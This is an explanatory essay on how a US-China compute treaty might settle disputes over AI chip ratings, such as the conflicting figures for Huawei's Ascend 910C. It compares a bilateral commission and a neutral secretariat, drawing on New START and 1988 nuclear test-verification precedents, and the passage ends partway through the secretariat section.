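# Expert panels or bilateral consensus: settling disputed AI chip ratings in a compute treaty

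## Chip ratings in a compute treaty and how they come to be disputed

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit the computing power that each may hold or use for artificial intelligence. Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic these models use, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A leading model needs thousands of accelerators working together. Accelerators are expensive, draw a lot of power and come from a handful of makers, so people who want to restrain AI by treaty tend to start with them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual argument that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Treating it as quantifiable assumes that the parties have agreed how to count it.

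Counting chips one by one would not work, because accelerators differ too much. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, worked out how many chips of various makes fit under a small allowance equal to sixteen of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. The answers in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, run from 80 of Google's TPU v5e down to 17 of its TPU v6e, with 50 of Nvidia's older A100 and 26 of Huawei's Ascend 910C in between. A treaty therefore needs a rating for each type of chip, meaning a number that fixes how much one chip of that type counts towards the limit. A state's total is then a sum over all the types it holds:

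total = (number of type A × rating of A) + (number of type B × rating of B) + …

A compute cap limits the total compute a state may have. Each chip type's rating is multiplied by the number of chips of that type, so the effect of a small rating error on the total grows with the stockpile. A state with a million chips of one type therefore has a strong interest in even a 0.01 difference in that type's rating.

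No such treaty exists. In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but concede that the political will for it is missing. The United States and China now talk about AI. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and the US side kept chip export controls out of the talks.

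Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The plans for it included shared testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told reporters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later neither side had explained how that would work, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed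 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). None of these agreements limits computing power or sets a method for counting it.

### Two units for counting chips

US export rules already sort accelerators by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is short:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers used

An operation is one multiplication or one addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and many chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying the operations per second by the bit length cancels that advantage. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations per second, so its TPP is the same.

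The other unit, the H100-equivalent, is the one in which the MIRI draft of Scher and colleagues sets its limits. It compares a chip's 16-bit speed with that of an H100:

rating in H100-equivalents = peak 16-bit operations per second (in trillions) ÷ 989

If a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves, dividing its TPP by 15,824 gives its H100-equivalent. Some newer chips don't follow this pattern exactly. The Atlas 350, an accelerator card that Huawei put on sale in March 2026, performs 425 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 804 trillion at 8 bits and 1,561 trillion at 4 bits, according to the reference page *ascend 910*. Its TPP is therefore 6,800, 6,432 or 6,244, depending on the bit length. A treaty that used TPP would have to specify which figure counts.

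Even the 989 figure depends on a convention. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, but that speed applies only when the tables of numbers contain zeros in a set pattern and the chip can skip them. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rating system built for a network of data centres in Shanghai, halves the advertised figure so that all chips are compared on the same basis. If negotiators measured other chips against the larger H100 figure and left those chips' own figures unchanged, every other rating would drop by half.

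### One chip with two ratings

Two papers published in 2026 give quite different speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910C, a chip made of two dies, separate pieces of silicon joined in one package. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, lists a peak of 378.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each die, or 757.8 trillion for the chip. Dividing that by the H100's 989 trillion gives 0.77 H100-equivalents. Rahman lists 230.4 quadrillion operations per second for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 such chips, which is 600 trillion per chip, or 0.61 H100-equivalents. He uses the same 600 trillion to calculate how many 910Cs fit under the sixteen-chip allowance.

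Suppose a treaty capped each side at one million H100-equivalents and China held only 910Cs. China could own about 1.31 million of them if each were rated at 757.8 trillion, or about 1.65 million at 600 trillion. The difference is about 343,000 chips, worth about $8.9 billion at the $26,000 per chip that Rahman assumes. A stockpile that exactly filled the cap under the lower rating would exceed it by 26% under the higher one. The sixteen-chip allowance has the same problem. Rahman's 26 chips, which he counts as just under sixteen H100-equivalents, come to almost twenty at the Shenzhen laboratory's figure.

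In such a dispute, China would be the owner (the state that holds or makes the chip) and the United States would be the challenger (the state that contests its rating). Under a cap, the owner wants a low rating and the challenger wants a high one. The low figure for this Chinese chip comes from an American institute and the high one from a Chinese laboratory, so each government would be citing the other country's researchers.

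A chip's peak speed is normally calculated by multiplying design numbers, and the Shenzhen figure is easy to reconstruct this way. TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, describes the first Ascend 910 as having 32 cores, each with 4,096 arithmetic units. Each unit performs one 16-bit multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, at a billion cycles per second. The peak is therefore 32 × 4,096 × 2 × 1 billion, or about 262 trillion operations per second, close to the 256 trillion that Xue and colleagues list for that chip. They give the 910C 25 cores per die. If each core still has 4,096 units, a clock speed of 1.85 billion cycles per second gives their figure of 378.9 trillion. That clock speed is inferred, but the same method reproduces their figure for the older Ascend 910B (20 cores, 294.9 trillion) with a clock speed of 1.8 billion. Since both figures fit round clock speeds,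 this suggests that both are ordinary design calculations.

Xue and colleagues also tested the 910C by having it multiply large tables of 16-bit numbers. It reached about 324 trillion operations per second per die, 85.5% of the listed peak. If both dies can sustain that speed at once, the whole chip performs about 648 trillion operations per second. Rahman lists its capacity as 600 trillion, which would then be too low, because a chip can't run faster than its peak. The two dies might slow each other down because they share a package, so the doubled figure needs its own test, but the result is fairly strong evidence against Rahman's figure.

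*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei's engineers, indirectly supports this. It reports that each chip processes 6,688 tokens (fragments of text) per second while reading a prompt, or 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second of capacity. Dividing the first number by the second gives a capacity of about 1,500 trillion operations per second. The engineers' software uses 8-bit numbers, which the Ascend design handles at twice the 16-bit rate, so the 16-bit figure should be near 750 trillion. Press and market reports give slightly higher figures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 780 trillion, and TrendForce, a market research firm, cites an analyst's estimate of 800 trillion.

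| Source for the 910C | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100-equivalents | Chips under a cap of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman | 600 | 0.61 | 1.65 million |
| Zuo and colleagues (derived) | about 750 | 0.76 | 1.32 million |
| Xue and colleagues | 757.8 | 0.77 | 1.31 million |
| Tom's Hardware | 780 | 0.79 | 1.27 million |
| TrendForce | 800 | 0.81 | 1.24 million |

Rahman's 600 is the outlier, and his table gives no source for it. It may have come from a since-deleted report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* cites that report as putting the 910C at 60% of the speed of an H100, and 60% of the H100's peak, rounded to a thousand trillion, is 600 trillion. If so, someone treated a remark about observed performance as a design peak. But this is a guess, and *Huawei Ascend 910* describes the 60% as consistent with the peak speeds of the two chips.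 The published evidence supports a rating close to 0.77. The gap probably reflects a weak input to one paper, not a difference in method between the two.

This is an easy case because all five sources are meant to state the same quantity for the same product, yet the highest figure is a third higher than the lowest.

### Nominal and measured ratings

All the ratings in the table are nominal, meaning they are calculated from a chip's stated or estimated specifications without testing the chip. A measured rating comes from running test workloads on the chip and comparing the results with those of a reference chip. The two ratings can differ widely, as they do for the Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C.

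Xue and colleagues list the 910B's nominal 16-bit speed as 294.9 trillion operations per second, or 0.30 H100-equivalents. Li and colleagues point out that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, so outsiders have to estimate them. Rahman uses 320 trillion, Li and colleagues use 376 trillion with a margin of 6%, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives 400 trillion. In H100-equivalents, the four figures range from 0.30 to 0.40, a wider relative spread than the gap between Rahman's and the Shenzhen laboratory's figures for the 910C.

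Li and colleagues rate the same chip at 0.74, again with the H100 as 1.00. The number appears in their appendix as described, but it is not a measurement of 16-bit speed, and the jump from 0.30 to 0.74 has several causes. Their scale has five parts. Arithmetic speed carries a weight of 35%, memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can fetch data) 25%, memory capacity 20%, the speed of the links to other chips 15% and energy efficiency 5%. On specifications alone the 910B scores as follows:

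0.35 × 0.380 + 0.25 × 0.478 + 0.20 × 0.800 + 0.15 × 0.436 + 0.05 × 0.665 = 0.51

The rise from 0.30 to 0.38 comes from a higher estimate of the chip's speed. The further rise to 0.51 comes from crediting memory, links and efficiency, where the 910B compares better with an H100 than it does in raw arithmetic. Only the rise from 0.51 to 0.74 reflects benchmarks, which the company behind the network ran internally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recompute the 0.74 from public specifications. They promised a report with the test conditions and raw results but had not archived it when they wrote. Under the imagined cap of one million, a rating of 0.30 would allow about 3.35 million of these chips, and a rating of 0.74 would allow about 1.35 million.

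The choice of scale can reverse the order of two chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under US export rules, with slow arithmetic and plenty of fast memory. By 16-bit speed it rates 0.15, well below the 910B. On the five-part scale, using specifications only, it rates 0.75, well above the 910B's 0.51. Benchmarks raise some chips' ratings and lower others'. AMD's MI300X falls from 1.55 on specifications to 0.89 in the company's tests, while the 910B and another Chinese accelerator, Muxi's C500, both rise by nearly half.

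It would be a mistake for an American negotiator to read too much into who gains in that list, because the incentives in a market run opposite to those in a treaty. Li and colleagues designed their unit for selling computing time, where sellers want high ratings, whereas a government under a cap would want its own chips to rate low. The benchmarks that rate the 910B generously in Shanghai would therefore help the United States in a dispute over Chinese stockpiles, and China would demand the raw data.

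More transparent tests also show that measured performance depends on the task. In trials by Xue and colleagues, the 910C reached 85.5% of its peak when multiplying tables of 16-bit numbers, but only about 70% in a related 32-bit format. When multiplying a table by a single column of numbers, a task limited by memory speed, both the 910B and the 910C managed only about one trillion operations per second. The newer 910C was therefore hardly better on that test, although its nominal speed per die is 28% higher. Xue and colleagues also warn that their results depend on the current state of Huawei's programming tools, so a chip's score could improve within a year without any change to the hardware.

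Dividing the 648 trillion operations per second that the 910C seems able to reach by the H100's 989 trillion gives 0.66, but this is not a measured rating, because 989 trillion is a nominal peak and an H100 running the same test would also fall short of it. A proper measured rating requires running the same task on both chips, each with software that suits it. Somebody must then also judge whether the programmers served both chips equally well.

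Nominal ratings are stable and easy to produce, and anyone with the specifications can check them. But they may count speed that a chip can never use, or leave out what makes it useful. Measured ratings better reflect the performance a developer gets from the hardware, but they require many more choices that the parties can dispute.

### Four kinds of disagreement

People can disagree about a rating for quite different reasons, and a laboratory that could end one such quarrel would be useless in another.

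Some disputes are about how a chip performs in a test that both sides accept. The conflict over the 910C is mainly of this kind. Rahman and the Shenzhen researchers give different values for the same property, and a bench test can rule out a value that is too low. A run at 648 trillion operations per second would rule out a peak of 600 trillion, but it would not prove that the peak is 757.8 trillion, because a test shows only that the chip can go at least that fast. To establish the peak, engineers would also have to confirm the number of cores, the width of each core and the clock speed.

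The 910B raises a different problem, which is what test to use. Two people could agree on all the facts and still rate it at 0.30 and 0.74, because one counts only 16-bit arithmetic while the other also counts memory and links and then adjusts for observed workloads. Either test can be defended, depending on what the parties fear. They might give most weight to fast arithmetic and fast links if they worry about the training of very large models, whereas memory bandwidth would matter more if they worry about millions of AI agents at work. More measurement cannot settle this, because the choice depends on what the cap is for. Ideally the negotiators would specify that in the treaty, but they cannot foresee every design, and a new chip with an unusual balance of speed and memory would reopen the question.

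Parties can also dispute what the treaty's words mean. Xue and colleagues report the 910C per die, and if "chip" meant a single die, the rating would be 0.38 instead of 0.77. Choosing between Nvidia's two advertised speeds for the H100, or among the three TPP values of the Atlas 350, raises the same kind of question. Product names can also mislead. According to CSET, Huawei probably intended the 910C to have twice as many active cores as the 910B, then cut its specifications to match the 910B's, possibly because of manufacturing problems. A 910C of that description would rate about 0.40, half of what most other sources give. Most likely, the name has covered more than one product. If so, parties could disagree about which hardware a treaty schedule means by "Ascend 910C". Careful definitions can prevent many of these disputes. Any that remain once the treaty is in force are matters of legal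 interpretation, though some engineering is needed to understand the options.

Finally, the challenger may suspect that the owner has hidden a capability. Chipmakers often sell one design in several versions with different numbers of working cores, since few chips leave the factory without a defect. The reference page on the Ascend series lists Huawei's 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 cores. If the maker could later switch the missing cores back on, a chip declared with 28 would gain up to 29% in speed, and a rating based on the declaration would be too low. There is no public evidence that Huawei has done this or that its disabled cores could be revived. But a test cannot rule out a hidden capability, because it shows only how a chip performs in the condition in which the owner hands it over. A challenger with this suspicion will therefore also ask for design files, a look at the bare silicon, or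 chips picked at random from a working data centre.

The same fact can start more than one of these disputes. Huawei's engineers report 24 cores per die for the 910C, while the Shenzhen laboratory reports 25. At the clock speed inferred from the laboratory's figures, one core fewer on each die would lower the rating from 0.77 to 0.74 and allow roughly 54,000 more chips under the imagined cap. One of the papers may contain a mistake, or Huawei may sell two versions under one name, in which case the dispute would be about the treaty's wording. A suspicious challenger could also take the difference as a sign that each die has a core in reserve. Someone has to decide which kind of dispute it is before it can be settled, and the two governments may disagree about that too.

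Treaties and contracts in other fields offer four procedures for such disagreements. In a joint commission, representatives of the treaty parties discuss the chip's rating and adopt one only by consensus. A technical secretariat, a standing international staff that works for all the parties, tests or inspects the chip and reports its findings. Under expert determination, an independent specialist decides a defined technical question, and the parties may agree in advance to be bound by the answer. In arbitration, here modeled on World Trade Organization panels, a panel formed for the dispute hears both sides on the facts and the law and makes a binding decision.

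## Settlement by agreement in a joint commission

In a joint commission, the two sides settle a dispute themselves or leave it unsettled. Washington and Moscow have handled disputes this way under successive nuclear treaties since 1972, and several of those disputes were about what should count towards a limit. None of the treaties covered chips, so applying their record to chip ratings requires inference.

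### From a question to an agreed statement

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments would "consider" questions about compliance and provide, "on a voluntary basis", the information either thought necessary. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* of 21 December 1972, each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and supporting staff. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

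The two commissioners signed their working rules in Geneva on 30 May 1973, in a protocol of the Standing Consultative Commission (1973). A commissioner with a doubt would tell his counterpart in advance when possible, but he could also raise it at a meeting without notice. Each side brought its own advisers and experts, and the commission could form working groups to prepare a specific matter. The commissioners could exchange messages between sessions. They could record any result they reached, with one copy for each side in English and Russian. Everything stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish it.

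The Standing Consultative Commission had no rule for what to do if its two commissioners disagreed. They took turns presiding, but neither had a casting vote, and no outside body could take up the dispute.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission with much the same design. According to the State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), the commission could "resolve" compliance questions, a stronger word than "consider", but it still needed both parties' consent. Its discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were public unless the parties chose otherwise. It could also make technical changes to the treaty's detailed rules that did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Larger changes were amendments, which needed the US Senate's consent.

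The same restriction would quickly cause problems in a compute treaty. Raising the Ascend 910C from 0.61 to 0.77 H100-equivalents looks like a correction to a technical table, but it would also cut the number of these chips that China could own under a cap by about a fifth. China could reasonably call that a change to its substantive rights. The drafters would have to state that the commission may change ratings without new ratification.

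Commissions have had less trouble agreeing on how to measure things. According to the State Department, the commission under the 1991 START treaty agreed on procedures for confirming the dimensions of the first stages of submarine-launched missiles. Its New START successor agreed on how each side would demonstrate the playback of data from missile test flights. Under that agreement, which the Defense Department has published, any ambiguity left after a demonstration went back to the commission.

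The 1972 commission also agreed on a harder question, which was how to distinguish defences against long-range missiles from theatre defences, which are meant to stop missiles of shorter range. The ABM Treaty limited only the former. A chronology from the Federation of American Scientists lists a US-Russian framework on 8 November 1995, a summit in Helsinki in March 1997 and the signing of the commission's agreed statements on 26 September 1997, nearly two years after the framework. The United States never ratified the statements. In 2000 the Russian parliament made its approval of another arms treaty, START II, conditional on that ratification, and START II never took effect.

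The commission failed to settle a dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Under the ABM Treaty, new early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a very large radar hundreds of kilometres inside its border, and raised it in the commission. The Soviet side answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two governments repeated these positions for six years. The dispute was settled only by a change of policy in Moscow, and in October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty.

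The commission's record looks much better in an American narrative of the treaty's history. According to that narrative, whenever the United States raised a question, the Soviet activity stopped or further information removed the concern. That may be true of smaller matters, but it is not true of the radar. The proceedings were private, so outsiders cannot easily check how many small matters there were.

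### The New START conversion dispute

New START limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 700 could be deployed, and to 1,550 deployed warheads. A launcher could be a silo, a vehicle or a single tube in a submarine. The parties had until 5 February 2018 to meet these limits. A party could remove a launcher or bomber from the count without destroying it, by converting it so that it could no longer fire nuclear weapons.

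The United States relied on this rule for 97 of its weapons. Each of its fourteen Trident submarines had 24 missile tubes, and the navy disabled four on each, or 56 in all. It started late, with the first reduction coming after September 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*. The air force converted 41 B-52H bombers. The United States also left out four training silos. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States declared a total of 800 in February 2018, which was exactly the limit.

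Russia rejected the subtraction. In a statement on 27 February 2018, its foreign ministry accused the United States of "unilaterally excluding" the tubes and bombers (TASS, *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*).

| Contested item | Number | What the United States did | Russia's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II launch tubes | 56 | Removed parts of the launch system and sealed the tubes | The seal can come off, and it hides the inside of the tube |
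| B-52H bombers | 41 | Cut the nuclear arming circuits and removed switches | Inspectors cannot confirm that the aircraft are unable to carry nuclear weapons |
| Training silos | 4 | Reclassified them as "training silos" | The treaty has no such category |
| Total | 101 | | |

With these 101 items added back, the American total was 901, nearly 13% over the limit. The two sides disagreed about whether the alterations were good enough to take these items off the list, not about how many submarines, bombers or silos there were.

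The technical argument about the submarines concerned a steel plate. Pavel Podvig, who runs the site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), found that the navy had removed the gas generators, which push a missile from its tube, and bolted the covers shut. *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) explains that this did not satisfy Russia because a crew could easily remove the plate, and while it was in place inspectors could not see whether the tube could still hold a missile. The United States would not let inspectors check that the parts were gone. It had also kept the bombers' attachment points for nuclear weapons because conventional weapons use them too. Russia asked for the converted bombers to be moved to bases without nuclear facilities, but the United States refused.

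Each side could find support in the treaty's wording. A conversion had to make the weapon incapable of nuclear use, and the other party had to be able to "confirm the results". If the method was ambiguous, the converting party had to demonstrate it. But the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes that the other party had no right to reject a method after seeing it demonstrated. The United States held that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could return to check that the tubes were still closed.

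Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, because a tube that could be reopened was better described as an empty launcher, and empty launchers counted. He became less sure after readers pointed him to a list of permitted procedures that included removing gas generators. He largely sided with the United States on the training silos, because the silos could not launch anything. Vaddi and Acton believe the United States acted in good faith but would probably have made the same objection if Russia had bolted down the plates. They may well be right, since each government read an ambiguous text in the way that suited its own count.

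The talks had begun well before the deadline. According to a Russian letter to members of the US Congress, described in The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt After Accusing U.S* (2019), the United States announced its method for converting the bombers in about 2015 and showed Russian inspectors the first converted aircraft by the end of that year. The inspectors also saw the altered tubes on one submarine, the *West Virginia*. Podvig reports that in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that would only have set out their disagreement, but they never issued it.

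The United States later offered a closer look at the steel plate and a cabinet-level written promise not to turn the bombers back into nuclear ones. The letter, dated December 2018, called these offers "a step in the right direction" and asked for more. In August of that year, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had told the journal *International Affairs* that discussions were continuing in the commission (Interfax, 2018). By February 2019 he was complaining that the Americans had stonewalled repeated requests for a verifiable solution (MPR News, 2019). In an interview quoted by TASS in early 2020, he spoke of "some progress" on the submarines but would not give details.

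The commission met twice in 2019 but could not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years without resolving the dispute. In May Russia again said that the United States was over the limit by 101, and the United States again replied that it was in compliance (The New Daily, 2021). The commission resumed work that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, but it did not settle the dispute.

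Russia called off a session of the commission planned for November 2022 in Egypt and refused to reschedule it, citing American conduct over the war in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association. On 28 February 2023 it notified the United States that it was suspending New START. The United States asked for an emergency session in March, and Russia refused. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists no sessions in 2023 or 2024, although the treaty required at least two a year. In May 2023 Ryabkov was still rejecting the American count, Sputnik (2023) reported. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

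The American count stood for eight years, from the declaration of February 2018 to the end of the treaty, because each party declared its own total and Russia could not change the American one. Podvig anticipated this in 2018, when he wrote that the only recourse was to get Russia to agree.

Events have since given some support to the Russian objection. Around the time the treaty expired, The Cipher Brief quoted Charles Richard, a former commander of US nuclear forces, who wanted the United States to start taking the covers off the four closed tubes on each submarine. Russia was right that the tubes remained usable, but this does not prove that the conversions broke the treaty, since the United States had never claimed that they were permanent.

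A dispute over an accelerator sold with some of its cores switched off could look much like this. Even if engineers from both countries agreed completely about the hardware, they would still have to decide whether a disabled but recoverable capability counts. The New START commission never settled the same question for nuclear arms.

### Test yields and the Nevada curve

The other long dispute was about a measurement, and it ended better. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, meaning an explosive force equal to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from a distance, using seismometers. An explosion sends out P waves, which are pressure waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and their strength gives the seismic magnitude. Magnitude rises with yield roughly as follows:

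magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) explains that the United States had declassified enough yields from its own tests to fit the formula for its Nevada site. It had no comparable figures for the Soviet sites at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic.

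Using the Nevada formula there gave the wrong answer. The rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the energy in P waves than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk, so a Soviet explosion produced a larger magnitude than an American one of the same yield. The constant a, in other words, is larger for the Soviet site. If it is larger by an amount d, the Nevada formula overstates Soviet yields by this factor:

overestimate = 10^(d ÷ b)

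A small difference in magnitude produces a large difference in estimated yield. With illustrative values of d = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the factor is about 2.4, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 360 kilotons.

American claims of Soviet cheating rested partly on estimates of this kind, and Evernden and Marsh concluded that the claims were wrong. By then seismologists had better evidence from surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers, and they used it to recalibrate the formula for Semipalatinsk. The seven largest Soviet tests there between 1976 and 1982 turned out to have almost the same yield, close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if weapons designers were working right up to a limit and respecting it.

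The scientific explanation did not end the dispute, because some people wanted nuclear testing to continue. Van der Vink and Paine, who followed the renegotiation of the treaty's verification rules from 1982 to 1990, argue that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic monitoring and presented it as a fatal flaw. An American government that doubted seismology could always ask for a better method before it ratified anything.

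### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987 senior specialists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes their plan, in which each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site and both would measure the yield there. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in 1988. The first explosion was in Nevada in August, and the second was at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

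The on-site method was hydrodynamic, meaning it tracked the shock wave through the rock close to the explosion. The American version used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed and shortened the cable, and instruments at the surface timed this with electrical pulses. A more powerful explosion crushes the cable faster. The measurement was made so close to the bomb that the deep rock under Kazakhstan did not affect it, and the cable did not reveal the bomb's design.

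Both governments could then compare the on-site yield with the seismic one. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, used existing curves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Semipalatinsk explosion from seismic waves, well under the limit. With the illustrative numbers above, the uncorrected Nevada formula would have given about 270 kilotons.

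The treaty was finally ratified on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) probably gives the success of the experiment too much credit for this, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, relations had improved, and both governments had asked the specialists to find a way to settle the dispute. Seismologists already knew about the seismic bias, but the experiment gave each government a result that its own people had obtained with their own instruments, which made it easier to drop the old position.

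### What a joint chip test could copy

The most useful feature to copy is reciprocity. The United States and China could each bring one disputed accelerator, making each the owner in one test and the challenger in the other. Both teams would run the same workloads on both chips and on a reference H100. Neither government could then write unfair rules for the other's chip without having them applied to its own.

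The seismic bias also has a close equivalent in computing. The 910C fell about 15% short of its peak in the Shenzhen laboratory's main test, and other designs may fall short by more or less. If a commission worked out the ratio of real to nominal speed on Nvidia chips and applied it to Huawei's, it would repeat the mistake of using the Nevada curve in Kazakhstan. By jointly testing a few chips from each maker, the parties could work out a separate correction for each design family and keep using easily obtained nominal ratings for the rest of the chips.

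Joint testing is harder for chips than it was for nuclear explosions in 1988, because the rating itself is at stake and an owner under a cap wants it to be low. The nuclear experiment compared two ways of measuring the same explosion, so the host gained nothing by setting off an unusually small bomb. In a chip test, either China or the United States could supply a slow sample or poor software. The challenger should therefore pick the chips at random from a working data centre. Each team should also write its own software for every chip, and the higher valid score should count, because a chip cannot run faster than its true peak. These measures would help only partly, because the engineers who know a chip best work for its maker and have the least reason to show how fast it can go.

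Timing a multiplication does not require the maker to hand over its design files, just as the cable did not reveal the bomb's design. But a joint test would not settle disputes over disabled cores or whether to count memory.

The testing could take days or weeks, but agreeing on the rules would take longer, judging by the gap between the Geneva meetings of 1987 and the explosions of the following summer. It would make sense to negotiate a standard chip test along with the treaty, before anyone knows which products the test will favour.

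### The case for consensus, and the veto

Supporters of a joint commission can first argue that it keeps sensitive information secret. Chipmakers guard their designs, and a government may be more willing to show data to one rival under agreed rules than to an international staff or a panel of lawyers. Privacy also lets a government correct a rating without publicly losing a dispute. If the American account is accurate, the early record of the 1972 commission fits this argument, because activities could stop without anyone having to admit wrongdoing.

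But either side can end the privacy by making a dispute public. Russia took the conversion dispute to the press in February 2018 and to Congress that December. By then each government had a public position to defend, and compromising would have looked like admitting that its position was wrong.

A stronger argument for settlement by agreement is that a government that has signed a rating cannot easily say later that foreigners imposed it. The best evidence for this is the Joint Verification Experiment, which persuaded governments that seismologists' papers had not. The theatre-defence statements of 1997 are evidence against it, or at least a warning, because officials signed them but the United States never ratified them. A rating that needs a vote in the US Senate could also go unratified, which is another reason to let the commission change ratings on its own authority.

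With a commission, the parties also don't have to find someone neutral, which may matter most between the United States and China. They have accepted this arrangement before, in their 2020 trade agreement, which left disputes to their own officials.

The main objection is that either side can block a settlement by refusing to agree, as the United States and Russia did over the steel plates, or by refusing to meet, as Russia did from November 2022. Refusing to meet also stops routine business. Under New START, the parties had to agree each year on how many missile launches they would exchange flight data for. According to the State Department, Russia would not discuss the number in 2024, so the parties did not set one and exchanged no data.

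Blocking hurts one side more than the other. While the commission was deadlocked, the United States kept its 101 items off the count, and the delay did it very little harm. In a chip dispute, the owner would have the same advantage if its own rating applied in the meantime. It could attend every session and answer every question while it accumulated more chips. A deadline, such as the one that bound the Joint Commission of the Iran nuclear deal, helps only if missing it has a consequence.

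The parties extended New START despite the conversion dispute. Russia's later suspension had much more to do with Ukraine, although the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) also cites unsatisfactory implementation. A treaty can survive one unresolved item for years, but unresolved chip ratings would accumulate. The United States converted its launchers once, whereas chipmakers keep releasing new accelerators, and each one needs a rating.

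New START's clause on new types of weapon was weak. A party that expected a new type to emerge could raise it in the commission, but both sides had to agree on whether it counted under the treaty. Vaddi and Acton expected this to end in "an irresolvable disagreement" while the owner remained free to deploy the weapon. They proposed that any new type should count automatically, so that the commission would negotiate only the details. An equivalent rule for accelerators would count every new chip from the day it enters service. That would remove one way of stalling, but the two governments would still have to agree on the chip's rating.

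## Rating by a neutral technical secretariat

A joint commission produces no rating when one side refuses to agree or attend, but a standing staff that works for all the parties can at least produce one. No international body rates chips today, so the procedure described here is inferred from how such staffs handle other technical questions and from chip tests that researchers have run.

### How a standing staff would rate a chip

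The owner would first register the chip by sending the secretariat the number of cores, the number of arithmetic units in each core, the clock speed, the memory and every name under which the maker sells the product. The staff could calculate a nominal rating from this information in a few minutes.

To check the document, inspectors would draw samples at random, as in a joint test. The size of the sample matters if the maker sells faster and slower versions under one name. If a share p of the chips are a faster version, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is:

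chance of catching the faster version = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one chip in ten is faster, a sample of 30 includes at least one of the faster chips 96% of the time, but a sample of five only 41% of the time.

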